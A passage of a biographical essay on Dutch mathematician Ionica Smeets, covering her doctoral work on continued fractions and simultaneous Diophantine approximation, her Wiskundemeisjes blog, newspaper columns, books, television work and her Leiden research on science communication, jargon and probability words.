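# Ionica Smeets: from number theory to a chair in science communication

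## Her training in mathematics and her doctoral thesis

Ionica Smeets (born in Delft, 1979) is a Dutch mathematician, columnist and television presenter who has been professor of science communication at Leiden University since July 2015. She studied in Delft from 1998 to 2005 and began doctoral research in number theory at Leiden in September 2005. From 2009 to 2011 she held a part-time post there researching the public understanding of science, and then worked as an independent science journalist until she became a professor.

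Science communication is the exchange between researchers and people outside their field, and also the academic study of how that exchange works. Science journalism is one part of the practice, in which journalists report on research for a newspaper or broadcaster and do not speak for the scientists. Press officers and researchers who give public talks also communicate science, but they are not working as journalists. Smeets has both practised and studied science communication. In *Enige beschouwingen over de waarde der wetenschapscommunicatie* ("Some reflections on the value of science communication"), the inaugural lecture with which she formally accepted her chair, Smeets (2016) called one of her own newspaper columns an example of doing science communication. She said her group's main task was to study it, even when colleagues asked for a press release or a festival.

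The CV printed with that lecture lists a first year in computer science at Delft University of Technology (1998–99), a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics there, and a master's degree cum laude in 2005. Smeets (2010) gives more detail in her doctoral thesis, *On continued fraction algorithms*. She changed subjects as soon as she had passed her first year, because she liked the mathematics courses far more than the rest. Cornelis (Cor) Kraaikamp, a Delft mathematician, got her interested in continued fractions and supervised her master's thesis on them. While writing it, she spent two months at Oregon State University with Thomas Schmidt, later a co-author. From December 2004 she also worked one day a week as the first national PR officer for Dutch mathematics. Six months into her doctorate, she and Jeanine Daems started the blog Wiskundemeisjes ("Maths girls").

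She defended the thesis on 16 June 2010, with Robert Tijdeman as supervisor and Kraaikamp as co-supervisor. It consists of an introduction and four co-authored articles. In the abstract, Smeets asked three questions. If a continued fraction gives two bad approximations, must a good one lie between them? How large is the entropy for a certain family of continued fractions? How do you approximate several numbers at once, quickly and with guaranteed quality?

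### Continued fractions and the case of pi

A continued fraction writes a number as a whole number plus 1 over (a whole number plus 1 over (a whole number plus …)). You find these whole numbers by removing the whole part, inverting the remainder and repeating. Pi gives 3, with 0.14159265… left over. Inverting that gives 7.0625…, so the next entry is 7. Inverting 0.0625… gives 15.996…, so the next is 15, followed by 1 and 292. Mathematicians write π = [3; 7, 15, 1, 292, …] and call the entries partial quotients, or digits. For an irrational number the list never ends.

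Cutting off the list gives an ordinary fraction, called a *convergent*. Pi's first convergents after 3 are 22/7, 333/106 and 355/113, each closer to pi than the one before. A fraction with a denominator of 100 million can easily be closer to a number than one with a denominator of 10, so the usual measure of an approximation also takes the denominator into account. For a fraction p/q near a number x, this measure is the *approximation coefficient*, q²|x − p/q|, and smaller values are better.

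| Convergent | Distance from pi | Approximation coefficient | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22/7 | 0.00126 | 0.062 | 15 |
| 333/106 | 0.0000832 | 0.935 | 1 |
| 355/113 | 0.000000267 | 0.0034 | 292 |

So a poor approximation sits between two good ones. The reason is in the last column. The coefficient of a convergent equals 1 divided by the sum of the next digit and two terms between 0 and 1. For 355/113 that is 1/(292 + 0.63 + 0.94), or 0.0034; for 333/106 it is 1/(1 + 0.003 + 0.066). Cutting the continued fraction just before a large digit therefore gives a good approximation. According to Scientific American's *What's So Great about Continued Fractions?*, the next fraction closer to pi than 355/113 has the denominator 16,604, and it is not much better.

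Every convergent of every irrational number has a coefficient below 1. By comparison, 314159/100000, which is pi cut off after five decimals, has a coefficient of 26,535.9. In 1798 Legendre proved that any fraction with a coefficient below 1/2 must be a convergent, so the recipe finds all of these very good approximations. Borel proved in 1905 that among any three consecutive convergents at least one has a coefficient below 1/√5, about 0.447. That constant can't be lowered because the continued fraction digits of the golden ratio are all 1, which makes its convergents the poorest approximations that convergents can be.

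### Is there a good one between every two bad ones?

Borel had already proved that three bad convergents cannot occur in a row if "good" means a coefficient below 1/√5, so a convergent between two bad ones must be good. In *Sharp bounds for symmetric and asymmetric Diophantine approximation*, Kraaikamp and Smeets (2008) asked whether such a convergent must also be good under a different measure, and they got a different answer.

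They start from the fact that the error of a convergent is always smaller than 1/(q·q′), where q is its own denominator and q′ that of the next convergent. The error therefore equals 1/(C·q·q′) for some C greater than 1, and D is defined as 1/(C − 1). A good approximation has a large C and a small D, which means its error is well below the limit. For pi, D is about 15 for 22/7, 312 for 333/106 and 462 for 355/113. Although 355/113 is the most accurate of the three, it ranks last because the next convergent has the denominator 33,102. This makes the limit extremely strict, and the error of 355/113 is only just below it.

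The method is geometric. At each place in the expansion, the digits still to come form one continued fraction (the "future"), and the digits already used, in reverse order, form another (the "past"). Both lie between 0 and 1, so they mark a point in a unit square, and D for the convergent just before that place is 1/(future × past). The square divides into rectangles on which the two digits that follow this convergent are fixed. Requiring both neighbouring convergents to be bad cuts out a region bounded by two curves, and the largest possible D for the middle convergent occurs at a corner of that region. J.C. Tong had published bounds in 2004 that always used the point where the two curves cross. Kraaikamp and Smeets noticed that this point sometimes falls outside the rectangle, in which case a tighter bound holds. They also gave a counterexample to Tong's companion theorem on C and repaired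 the theorem.

When a convergent's two neighbours have D above 2.9 and above 3.6, its own D depends on the two digits that follow it. If both digits are 1, its D is below 2.30, which is better than either neighbour's. If they are 17 and 29, its D never drops below 17 × 29 = 493 and can come as close as you like to 540 (Tong's bound was 847.79). So the answer for this measure is no, because with large digits the middle convergent is bad as well. For example, pi's convergent 333/106 has a D of 312, and its neighbours have 15 and 462.

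Suitably weighted areas in the square correspond to long-run frequencies, so the same picture shows how often such things happen. The formula of Kraaikamp and Smeets implies that, for almost every number, about 56 per cent of the convergents have a D of 10 or less. The average of D is still infinite because rare huge values dominate it.

### Entropy and "quilting"

Rounding down is only one way to make a continued fraction. At the second step for pi, the recipe rounded 15.9966 down to 15, though 16 looks more sensible. Rounding to the nearest whole number throughout gives 22/7, then 355/113, then 104348/33215, and skips the poor approximation 333/106. In 1954 David Rosen replaced whole numbers by whole multiples of λ = 2cos(π/q), where q is now a fixed whole number of at least 3, to study certain groups. Dajani, Kraaikamp and Steiner (2007), in *Metrical theory for α-Rosen fractions*, added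 a parameter α that shifts the point at which rounding switches from down to up. Smeets admitted in her Dutch summary that the result looks somewhat bizarre at first sight. It is attractive because it includes the ordinary continued fraction as the case q = 3, α = 1, so a theorem about the whole family covers that case too.

Each of these recipes, applied repeatedly, is a dynamical system with an *entropy*, which is roughly the average rate at which the recipe drives two nearly equal starting numbers apart. For the ordinary continued fraction, the entropy is π²/(6 log 2), about 2.37. The thesis examined how the entropy changes as α changes.

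Kraaikamp, Schmidt and Smeets (2009), in *Natural extensions for α-Rosen continued fractions*, answered this without computing the entropy again. They used the *natural extension*, the planar region of futures and pasts on which the recipe becomes reversible, which always has the same entropy as the recipe. Other mathematicians had already drawn this region for α = 1/2. Changing α gives some points a different digit, so one removes the rectangles where those points used to land and adds the rectangles where they land now. One then follows both sets under further steps of the recipe. After a small number of steps (two, in the classical case q = 3), the removed and added pieces land exactly on top of each other, and no further changes are needed. The new region is a rearrangement of the old one, so the entropy is the same. They called this method "quilting".

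The entropy stays at its value for Rosen's original fractions as α varies over an interval. For q = 8, that interval runs from about 0.462 to 0.541. Just below its lower end, the region splits into separate pieces. For odd q, the interval ends before α reaches its maximum, and beyond that point the entropy decreases.

Quilting was useful soon afterwards. *Natural extensions and entropy of α-continued fractions* (2010) constructs the region for every α from 0 to 1 in the case q = 3 and proves that the entropy varies continuously over that range. Experience with quilting was one of the stated reasons for expecting the region to have the shape it did.

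### Several numbers at once

Suppose you want to approximate several numbers a₁, …, aₙ by fractions with the same denominator q. Dirichlet proved in 1842 that, under a mild condition on the numbers, there are infinitely many q for which every q·aᵢ lies within q^(−1/n) of a whole number. He used the drawer principle, by which some drawer must hold at least two balls if there are more balls than drawers. His proof shows that such denominators exist but does not help find them. At the time of the thesis, no known efficient method was guaranteed to meet Dirichlet's bound. *Finding simultaneous Diophantine approximations with prescribed quality* (Bosma and Smeets, 2010) gives a method that is only guaranteed to come within a known factor of it.

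The tool is lattice reduction. A lattice is a regular grid of points, made by adding and subtracting whole multiples of a few basis vectors. The same grid has many bases, most of them long and skewed. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, turns any basis into one whose vectors are fairly short and nearly perpendicular. It does so by swapping neighbouring vectors and subtracting multiples of one from another, and it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. (Hendrik Lenstra sat on Smeets's thesis committee.)

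For a common denominator, the Bosma–Smeets algorithm goes as follows.

1. Build a grid in n + 1 dimensions whose points have the coordinates q·a₁ − p₁, …, q·aₙ − pₙ and c·q, for whole numbers q and pᵢ and a small constant c. A short vector in this grid has small errors in all the first n places and a q that is not too large.
2. Run LLL on it.
3. Read q off the first vector of the new basis.
4. Divide c by 2^(n+1). A large q now adds less to the length of a vector, and the guaranteed bound on the errors halves.
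5. Stop if the bound on q has passed a maximum chosen beforehand. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The new part is running LLL repeatedly. A single run gives one denominator q, for one trade-off between the size of q and the size of the errors. Lowering c step by step imitates an ordinary continued fraction, which gives a series of ever better approximations. For two numbers and denominators up to a million, ten runs are enough.

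With two numbers, for every bound Q from about 23 up to the maximum, the output is guaranteed to contain a q no larger than Q for which both errors q·aᵢ − pᵢ are at most 4.76/√Q. The square root is the best possible power of Q. The constant 4.76 is a trade-off for speed and depends only on how many numbers there are (for ten numbers it is about 14.4). Bosma and Smeets also treated a more general problem, with combinations of m unknown whole numbers in place of the single q, and gave a version of the algorithm in exact fractions that provably runs in polynomial time. They proved that if the algorithm returns only mediocre approximations, there are no very good ones over a certain range of denominators.

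Van Frankenhuijsen and Voskanian (2023), in *A note on the quality of simultaneous Diophantine approximations obtained by the LLL algorithm*, kept the algorithm and tightened the analysis. Their bound on the error is smaller by a factor of 2^(m/n), which lowers the 4.76 to 3.36. They called the improvement significant. It is large for a single combination of many numbers, but for approximations with a common denominator it shrinks as the count of numbers grows, to about 7 per cent for ten. They also let the user choose the size of the reduction in step 4, so that more runs can give a tighter guarantee.

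All these constants describe the worst case, so a smaller constant in the theorem need not mean that the algorithm computes better fractions. The survey *Rational Approximations and Multidimensional Continued Fractions* describes LLL as working quite well in practice for finding approximations, while its average behaviour remains poorly understood.

### The doctoral years

Smeets found research hard and rather lonely, according to *On continued fraction algorithms* (2010), an article about her thesis in the Dutch mathematics journal NAW. The best weeks were when Schmidt visited Delft and the three of them worked on quilting at a blackboard. The worst moment came when Tijdeman spotted an error in what should have been the final version, and she thought it could never be fixed. In the end some lemmas had to change, but all the results still held. After she described the episode in a newspaper,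 fairly well-known mathematicians wrote to her about similar moments. She had no teaching duties at Leiden, which left time for journalism and popular talks, and she told NAW that no other job would have given her so much freedom.

Dutch doctoral candidates defend a thesis along with a list of short propositions, some of which fall outside the subject of the thesis. In her eighth, Smeets complained that many mathematicians who model problems from other fields fit the model to the mathematics they know instead of to reality. In her ninth, she wrote that it is easy to make the general public enthusiastic about mathematics.

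## Blog, newspaper column, books and television

### Two students and a blog

Daems was also a doctoral student in Leiden when the blog began in March 2006. Before the two met, a mutual friend had jokingly called them "Wiskundemeisjes" because both were girls studying mathematics, and they used the name for the blog. Smeets later attributed part of their success to the name, since many people found the combination of mathematics and girls surprising.

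In *Math Girls Rule*, the Utrecht mathematician Gunther Cornelissen (2008) wrote that Smeets and her co-blogger only meant to post the titbits they talked about over lunch at the mathematics institute. His article, written in English, came out around the time of a European mathematics congress in Amsterdam. He wrote that the blog offered strange deaths of mathematicians, songs from YouTube, jokes, biographies, puzzles, and knitting instructions for a Klein bottle (a closed surface with no inside or outside). He called it a success because the two had become nationally famous, appeared on television as celebrities and won two prizes. He also thought they had made the Dutch public much more aware of mathematics, and of women in it.

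He based that last claim on the comments under some of the posts and gave no visitor numbers. Comments from a blog's keen readers can't show what the rest of the country knows about mathematics. Cornelissen was also sympathetic to the blog, as he had contributed to it himself.

His contribution was to a monthly series in which a mathematician introduced a favourite living colleague. Roger Penrose picked Michael Atiyah, Hendrik Lenstra picked Bjorn Poonen, and Cornelissen picked Yuri Manin. In 2008 Smeets asked Matilde Marcolli, a plenary speaker at the Amsterdam congress, for her favourite, but she refused to name one. Le Bruyn translated the resulting post in *best of 2008 (1)*. Marcolli said she had favourite ideas and did not care who had discovered them. Many results are the work of several people, and she thought it a mistake to build science around personalities, adding that she threw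 popular science books away as soon as the anecdotes began.

Smeets replied that nobody learns much Galois theory from reading about Galois's turbulent life, but that a reader who enjoys the story may go on to mathematics they would otherwise never have found. She conceded that almost all popular science books are more about anecdotes than science, and asked her readers whether they wanted more mathematics. Le Bruyn sided with Marcolli on popular writing in general, but Wiskundemeisjes was still his favourite mathematics blog in Dutch.

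The prizes came from outside mathematics, so they are better evidence than Cornelissen's article that the blog also appealed to non-mathematicians. In March 2007 it won two Dutch Bloggies, annual awards for weblogs, according to Nieuw Archief voor Wiskunde's *Nieuws* (2007). A jury of media people named it best themed blog and best-written blog, and the public also voted it best written. The jury liked its direct style without clichés and recommended it to innumerate Dutch people such as the poet Ingmar Heytze, whom the Wiskundemeisjes had criticized for a remark about prime numbers. GeenStijl won the prize for best weblog overall. On 29 September 2007 the Wiskundemeisjes also won the "interactive" category of an award from a society of new film and television makers, according to Leiden University's *Wiskundemeisjes win NFTVM award*.

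Within two months they were appearing regularly on television. From 15 November they had their own short item in every episode of a schools series on the uses of mathematics. Leiden University's *Wiskundemeisjes on television* announced the series for 9.30 in the morning.

### Three doors and a great many letters

The blog also led to a column in the national daily de Volkskrant, which Daems and Smeets shared from 2010. Smeets's CV lists the paper among her freelance clients from 2004 onwards, which may be why people date her start there differently. Her publisher, Nieuwezijds, wrote in *Ionica Smeets* in 2019 that she had been writing about numbers for the paper for ten years, though that figure may be rounded.

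On 16 April 2011, under the heading Wiskundemeisjes, Smeets wrote about a classic puzzle. A quiz contestant picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the two doors the contestant didn't pick and shows a goat. Should the contestant switch to the other closed door?

Her answer was yes, because switching doubles the chance of winning. The first choice has a 1/3 chance of being the car, and a contestant who stays wins only in that case. Switching wins whenever the first choice was a goat, which has a chance of 2/3. Smeets also explained it with many more doors. If the host opens all the others except one, hardly anybody would want to stay with their first pick.

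She had worried that the puzzle was too well known, but the paper received more letters about it than about almost any other subject on its science pages, and many of them were angry. One reader asked why de Volkskrant did not hire somebody who had studied mathematics. Three days after the column, the opinion editors printed a letter from a reader who argued that the two remaining doors each had a 2/3 chance of hiding the car, so switching made no difference. Smeets pointed out in her inaugural lecture that these chances add up to 4/3. More letters followed, and eventually the editors stopped printing them.

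No mathematician who wrote to her disputed the answer, but a few rightly wanted the rules stated more precisely. The answer of 2/3 depends on the host always opening a door with a goat. If he opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to find a goat, the chance would be 1/2 for each of the remaining doors, because he is more likely to find a goat when the contestant has picked the car.

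In her next column, on 30 April, Smeets tried again. This time she ended by referring readers to a simulation and suggesting that they play the game many times themselves. In a hundred games, switching wins about 67 times. The letter she called the best of all came from a man who, with his wife, had spent whole evenings at the kitchen table playing with cups and coins. He still didn't understand it after both of her explanations, but counting the results had convinced him that she was right.

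### "Ionica saw a number"

Smeets later had a weekly column of her own, "Ionica zag een getal" ("Ionica saw a number"), in Sir Edmund, a magazine of de Volkskrant. By 2019 she was writing for the paper's science section. In February 2023 the biographical note in her *Waarom feiten niet altijd overtuigen* ("Why facts do not always convince") still listed the newspaper columns among her activities.

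Smeets often starts a column from a single number. The first piece in *Superlogisch: Hoe getallen je helpen om de wereld beter te begrijpen* ("Super logical: How numbers help you understand the world better"; Smeets, 2019), a collection of her revised newspaper columns, is about the dangers of exams and starts from 0.05. That is how many relatives die per 100 American students in a week with no exam coming up, according to figures the lecturer Mike Adams published in 1990. In the week before an exam, he counted slightly more than 1 per 100. Grandmothers died 24 times as often as grandfathers, and students with poor marks lost the most relatives.

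With a straight face, Smeets passes on Adams's explanation that relatives worry themselves to death over the marks. His remedies include admitting only students without families. She then turns to the social psychologist Lee Jussim, who told his students that the resit would be hellishly difficult. The number of deaths just before the regular exam dropped sharply, and Jussim concluded that the method could save 80 per cent of the grandmothers.

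She then applies the figures to her own exam, which about 400 students were due to take, so she could expect about four reported deaths. At the rate for ordinary weeks, 400 students would lose 0.2 relatives, so on Adams's figures nearly all of the reported deaths would be excuses. A lecturer will gladly write a new exam for a student in mourning, but not for one who has made up a dead grandmother, and the figures don't show whether a particular student is telling the truth. The joke has led to a real statistical question, namely what an average can tell you about a single case.

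Another column began with a reader asking her opinion of Baudet, presumably the politician Thierry Baudet. Smeets wrote instead about his great-grandfather Han, a mathematician who died young in 1921. He conjectured that however you divide the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … into two groups, for any length you choose, one of the groups contains a sequence of that length with equal steps, such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

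She let readers try a small case, dividing the numbers 1 to 9 into two groups so that neither contains three equally spaced numbers. This is impossible. If 3 and 5 are in the same group, then 1, 4 and 7 must all go in the other, because each forms an equally spaced sequence with 3 and 5. But 1, 4 and 7 are also equally spaced. The remaining cases are similar. The numbers 1 to 8 can still be divided this way, with 1, 2, 5 and 6 in one group and 3, 4, 7 and 8 in the other. Van der Waerden proved the conjecture in 1927. Smeets ended by giving her opinion, as promised, that she was against dividing the natural numbers into two classes.

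This comes close to what Marcolli had asked for, as the column uses the family connection only as an introduction and is mostly about the theorem. Other columns contain hardly any mathematics. One starts with the 0.8 per cent of more than 600 primary school children, or about five, who could name a moorhen. Smeets's doctoral student Michiel Hooykaas had shown them a picture of the bird, and some of the others guessed "turkey" or "water cow". Smeets then discussed a British study in which eight-year-olds recognised almost 80 per cent of Pokémon characters and fewer than half of the real animals, before turning to the pleasure of learning about ordinary things.

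She also used the column to complain about the password rules for her university account. Every six months she had to choose a new password of 8 to 13 characters, with at least one digit and no symbols. Smeets argued that such rules make passwords weaker, because people follow them in the laziest way they can, putting a capital at the front and a higher number at the end each time. She preferred diceware, in which you throw a die five times and look up the result in a list of 6⁵ = 7,776 ordinary words, one for each possible outcome. You do this six times and use the six words as your password.

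Smeets did not say how many passwords this allows, but the number is 7,776⁶, or about 2.2 × 10²³, slightly more than the number of random strings of thirteen letters and digits. Six common words are therefore as hard to guess as the strongest password the university would accept. Her own password began with "geheel hommel" ("entirely bumblebee") and was 32 letters long, far over the limit, so she ended up making one that followed the rules.

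### Independent journalist and television presenter

As an independent journalist from 2011 to 2015, Smeets worked for de Volkskrant, the broadcaster KRO and the Dutch edition of New Scientist, among others. For five years she wrote a column, "Het keerpunt" ("The turning point"), for the mathematics journal Nieuw Archief voor Wiskunde.

Early in 2012 Smeets co-presented eight episodes of De Rekenkamer, a KRO programme that works out what things cost, in place of Sofie van den Enk. She and Van den Enk presented the mathematics programme Eureka together in 2013. Smeets also made a programme called Factcheckers, and in December 2015, after her appointment in Leiden, she began presenting the Nationale Wetenschapsquiz (National Science Quiz) with Pieter Hulst. She made short clips for schools with Diederik Jekel on subjects such as exponential growth and misleading pie charts. In one of them Smeets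 explains that words for chance can mislead because some people take "probable" to mean 70 per cent and others 90.

The talk show De Wereld Draait Door also invited her to explain science. On 17 August 2014 she was the guest on Zomergasten, in which one person spends an evening discussing television clips they have chosen. That month she also competed in the quiz De Slimste Mens ("The smartest person") and almost reached the final round. These invitations are a sign of how well known she had become, since Zomergasten is built around the guest rather than a subject.

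### Books and photo comics

The Wiskundemeisjes published their first book, *Ik was altijd heel slecht in wiskunde* ("I was always very bad at maths"), in October 2011. The title is a remark that mathematicians often hear at parties. Daems and Smeets wrote the book for people with or without a talent for maths. According to the publisher, Nieuwezijds, it covers numbers, probability, codes, logic and geometry, with puzzles and things to make. It became a bestseller and won the Zilveren Tulp ("Silver Tulip") in 2012.

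One question in it is how to approximate pi with toothpicks. The classic method is to draw parallel lines one toothpick's length apart and drop toothpicks on them at random. Each has a chance of 2/π, about 64 per cent, of crossing a line. Dividing twice the number of toothpicks by the number of crossings gives an estimate of pi. The method is easy to try at home, but it converges very slowly, so it is a poor way to compute pi.

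Daems kept working with young people. She became an editor of the youth mathematics magazine Pythagoras and helped run mathematics camps for school pupils, according to Nieuwezijds' *Jeanine Daems*.

Smeets and the philosopher Bas Haring compiled *Vallende kwartjes* ("Pennies dropping", 2010), an anthology of readable science. In 2014 she published a handbook on communication for scientists. In *Zoete kinderen eten geen suiker* ("Sweet children don't eat sugar", 2016) she checked popular beliefs about pregnancy and parenting, such as the belief that listening to Mozart while pregnant makes the baby smarter.

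Smeets and Ype Driessen make photo comics for New Scientist in which they both appear as characters. The title of their collection, *De verrassende verjaardagen* ("The surprising birthdays"), refers to the chance that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday, which is just over 50 per cent. This surprises most people because they think of the 23 people rather than the 253 pairs they form. Smeets has also appeared as a cartoon character named Pionica in the Dutch Donald Duck.

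*Superlogisch* (2019) contains 59 of her columns, on subjects from bra sizes and supermarket discounts to the national budget, followed by seven tips for understanding the world with numbers. Its publisher, Nieuwezijds, quotes favourable reviews. In one of them, from her former journal Nieuw Archief voor Wiskunde, the reviewer doubted that many people could switch as quickly as she does between everyday sums and mathematical puzzles.

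Smeets worked on *Rekenen voor je leven* ("Calculating for your life", 2021) for about seven years with the children's author Edward van de Vendel, as she says in Leiden University's *Children's book award for the math lesson of a lifetime*. In the book, a class of ten- and eleven-year-olds rebels against its boring arithmetic book and signs a contract with the teachers. For the rest of the year, each child may ask one question that matters in their own life, and the class works on one question a week. The questions include how to get rich and whether peeing in the shower is really good for the environment.

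The book combines a story with all the arithmetic from the last two years of Dutch primary school. Smeets visited schools to ask teachers and pupils what it should contain. Floor de Goede drew the comics that explain the sums. Smeets chose comics partly because of hospital research in which comics used for obtaining informed consent had helped people identify with the characters.

The book won a Zilveren Griffel ("Silver Slate Pencil"), one of the highest Dutch awards for children's books, in the non-fiction category. In its report, which Smeets put on her website, the jury praised the lively dialogue, the way the questions come from what happens to the children, and how Smeets turns those questions into sums that readers can follow. It also liked the mix of cultures in the class and the attention to women who were good at arithmetic. De Goede's drawings won a Bronzen Penseel ("Bronze Brush"),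 an award for illustration.

All the members of the Griffel jury wished they had had the book at primary school and thought the approach would have made arithmetic far more fun. They were adults imagining themselves as children, though, and a literary jury had no reason to test whether the approach also makes a class better at arithmetic.

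## The Leiden chair, her arguments and her research

### Back to the university

Before she became professor of science communication, Smeets worked as a postdoc with Bas Haring on how best to present science to the general public. Their anthology *Vallende kwartjes* grew out of that research. She published *Het exacte verhaal* ("The exact story"), a handbook for scientists, in 2014, while she was a journalist.

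The chair began as a one-day-a-week post and grew to four days in March 2016. In an interview that Leiden University published on her appointment, Smeets said she wanted to turn the small science communication group into an institute and do research that would give scientists practical tips. She also planned to teach at every level, from science journalism for first-year students to communication training for doctoral candidates, and to keep writing her columns to stay in touch with practice.

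Smeets had noticed that Leiden's scientists were rather sceptical about her subject. Many assumed that people went into science communication because they weren't good enough for research. Some complained to her that her work was just showing her face on television, and then asked whether she could get them onto a talk show. The courses didn't help, because outside companies often taught them, using trainers who knew a lot about communication but little about science.

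In her inaugural lecture she called this prejudice the Carl Sagan effect, after the astronomer whom the US National Academy of Sciences rejected even though he had a better publication list than some of its members. She answered it with studies in which scientists who popularise their work publish more than their colleagues and are cited more often. They also work longer weeks. These findings are evidence against the idea that popularisers are failed researchers, but they don't show that popularising makes anyone a better researcher.

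Publicity itself seems to bring citations. Medical papers that the New York Times covered in the 1970s got about seventeen citations in their first year, compared with ten for papers it didn't cover. A strike in 1978 made it possible to test whether the newspaper had simply picked better papers. For three months, the editors kept choosing and writing up papers for an edition that no reader saw, and those papers got no more citations than the others. Smeets liked this study for its cleverness and compared it to an elegant proof.

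### Against gut feeling

In the lecture, Smeets mainly argued that science communication must itself be based on research. According to Leiden University's *Communication, too, has to be based in science*, she found it strange that people who deal with science so often rely on gut feelings when they communicate it. Her example was campaigns that use girls as role models to attract more girls to technical subjects. She cited research in which a nerdy girl at an information day attracted fewer female students than a young man who played tennis or the guitar.

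Another example came from a British study of antibiotic resistance. Everyone interviewed thought that patients become resistant, when in fact the bacteria do. Scientists' figures meant to show how serious the problem was, such as 700,000 deaths a year, made little impression. One person found the explanation worrying but would not apply it to their own life without a personal story.

Smeets also reported research that counts against always telling stories, which found that audiences consider a speaker who opens with an anecdote more engaging but less credible. Which matters more depends on what the speaker wants to achieve, and she has made this her first piece of advice. In Heidelberg University's *How Does Science Communication Work?* (2022), she said that informing people and changing their attitudes are very different aims, and that a visit to a primary school may have neither. On such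 a visit, she only wants the children to go home thinking that science could be exciting for them.

She took the argument further in a lecture for the university's anniversary on 8 February 2023. In *Why we aren't always convinced by facts*, Smeets (2023) objected to what researchers call the deficit model, the common assumption among scientists that the public lacks knowledge, interest or trust and that experts should fill the gap by explaining things. She argued that the gap often doesn't exist. In a recent poll, the Dutch gave science a 7.4 for trust, their highest score for any institution. When people do have doubts, those doubts may be about values. She quoted her colleague Noelle Aarts, who pointed out that one researcher may look for biological pest control and another for less harmful pesticides. Both can produce objective knowledge, but their choice of problem isn't neutral.

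Smeets therefore prefers public engagement, in which scientists involve people and listen to them. She had more evidence against the deficit model than for this alternative, whose benefits she described as an intention. One of her examples also makes the contrast between the two less sharp. During the Covid pandemic, researchers asked Dutch people with weak reading skills why they had not been vaccinated. Most had nothing against vaccination, but some didn't know how to make an appointment and others thought they would have to pay. These people did lack information, but a vaccine expert would not have thought to give it to them, and the researchers had to talk to them to find out what it was.

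Smeets advises scientists to set a goal and choose an audience before they communicate, and to check afterwards whether it worked. Many choose a medium first, for example by starting a podcast because podcasts are popular, without asking whether the people they want to reach are looking for one about their work. She doesn't want every scientist to do science communication, and would rather leave out those who see it as a box to tick. She thinks universities should give the others time for it and judge them seriously on the results.

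### "Isn't it all just lying?"

After Smeets recommended story arcs, clever metaphors and less jargon in a talk to researchers, the first question from the audience was whether all science communication isn't really just lying. She answered it in *Lessen voor The Tower of Science* ("Lessons for the Tower of Science"), her response to the novelist David Mitchell at the 2024 Van der Leeuw lecture (Smeets, 2024).

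She replied that nobody can give only the bare facts. A doctor can tell a patient "you have a 20 per cent chance of being alive in five years" or "you have an 80 per cent chance of dying within five years". These mean the same, but people make different decisions after hearing them. Dutch family doctors have a guideline to communicate neutrally in such cases, and Smeets asked what on earth would be neutral. Saying both sentences confuses patients, and a table of figures leaves them to make up their own story.

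Smeets argued that scientists should give listeners a story in which the facts are right, because listeners will turn loose facts into a story anyway. To show this, she borrowed an exercise from her Norwegian colleague Jo Røislien and asked the audience to think of the words "winter", "reindeer" and "socks". People tend to put the reindeer in the snow. Some then hang the socks by a fireplace, while others, especially students, put them on the antlers.

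This is a good answer to the charge that choosing and ordering facts is dishonest. But she went further. As a doctoral student, she had lunch with a science journalist she admired, who told her he had opened a report on the CERN particle accelerator with the view of the Alps from his plane. Clouds had hidden them, so he had used an aerial photograph. She cycled back to her institute disillusioned. She now thinks he was completely right, because the weather had nothing to do with the scientific facts.

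But the journalist claimed to have seen something he had not, which is closer to what the questioner meant. It also fits badly with another of her lessons, that scientists should use details only someone who was there could know. Her example was a laboratory that smelled of damp forest because of the bacteria growing there. Such details make an expert credible only if readers trust that the expert was there.

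She has the same complaint about the passive sentences in scientific papers. When a student writes that a questionnaire "was administered", she asks in the margin whether zombies did it. The passive hides the people who chose the locations, travelled to them and talked to the participants.

### What experts and lay people hear

On her university profile, Smeets describes her group's mission as understanding how science communication works, in order to improve the interaction between science and society, especially for disadvantaged groups. Much of the group's research compares what experts think they are saying with what other people hear.

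Smeets's work on jargon began with a television item about forest fires. A co-author had sent it to her as an example without any jargon, but it mentioned water erosion, wind erosion, a humus layer and "poor soil" in quick succession. "Poor soil" uses an ordinary word with a special meaning, which is a more deceptive kind of jargon because neither side notices the problem.

Venhuizen, Hut and colleagues (2019), in *Flooded by jargon*, looked for such words in communication about water, where a misunderstanding could matter during a flood or a drought. They surveyed 34 experts and 119 lay people on 22 water-related terms and pictures. The two groups differed profoundly on words as ordinary as "river" and "river basin", but agreed much more about the pictures.

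This supports Smeets's distrust of intuition, since few hydrologists would think of "river" as jargon. But there were only 34 experts, and people who define a river differently may still understand a flood warning. Hut (2019) noted in *Geosciences column flooded by jargon* that "flood" was one of the words the two groups tended to agree on. He suggested that a scientist who talks about floods on television should perhaps stand at a flood site rather than in front of a pile of books.

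Words for chance are a harder case, because many organisations have tried to fix their meaning. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 per cent. In medicine, "common" side effects officially affect 1 to 10 per cent of patients. But patients in an earlier study who read that constipation was common expected it to affect 34 per cent of people.

In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) tested 29 Dutch expressions that a popular news site often used. They put each one into an everyday sentence that readers would have no strong expectations about, such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked", and asked people to mark the probability on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent. Of the 1,004 people who started the survey in 2018, 881 remained after the team removed unfinished answers and people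 whose native language was not Dutch.

The answers varied widely. For "very likely" they ranged from about 70 to 95 per cent, and much of that range is below what the IPCC means by the term. The percentages for opposite terms also didn't add up to 100. (In an older English study, "quite likely" averaged 79 per cent and "quite unlikely" 11.) Statisticians disagreed among themselves as much as everyone else did, so training in probability doesn't seem to make people agree on what these terms mean.

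The participants were volunteers from statisticians' mailing lists and the authors' Twitter accounts, one of which had over 60,000 followers, so they don't represent the Dutch population. The slider also forced people to give one number for each word, though a word may cover a range. Neither problem makes it likely that the public agrees on what these words mean.

Smeets advises using numbers as well as words and occasionally asking people how they understand them. That is sensible, but the survey didn't test whether it works. Willems (2021) wrote that words alone are not enough, but that nobody had yet found the full solution, and advised patients to ask for clarification when a doctor uses such a word. More than 6,000 people read Smeets's blog post about the study, according to Leiden University (2021), and a newspaper columnist used it to argue for a short course in probability instead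 of another press conference about the coronavirus.

### Where exaggeration begins

In her inaugural lecture, Smeets told scientists, who like to blame journalists for bad science news, to look at their own universities first. Her reason was that researchers in Cardiff had traced much of the exaggeration in British health news to university press releases. She then worked on a Dutch version of that study.

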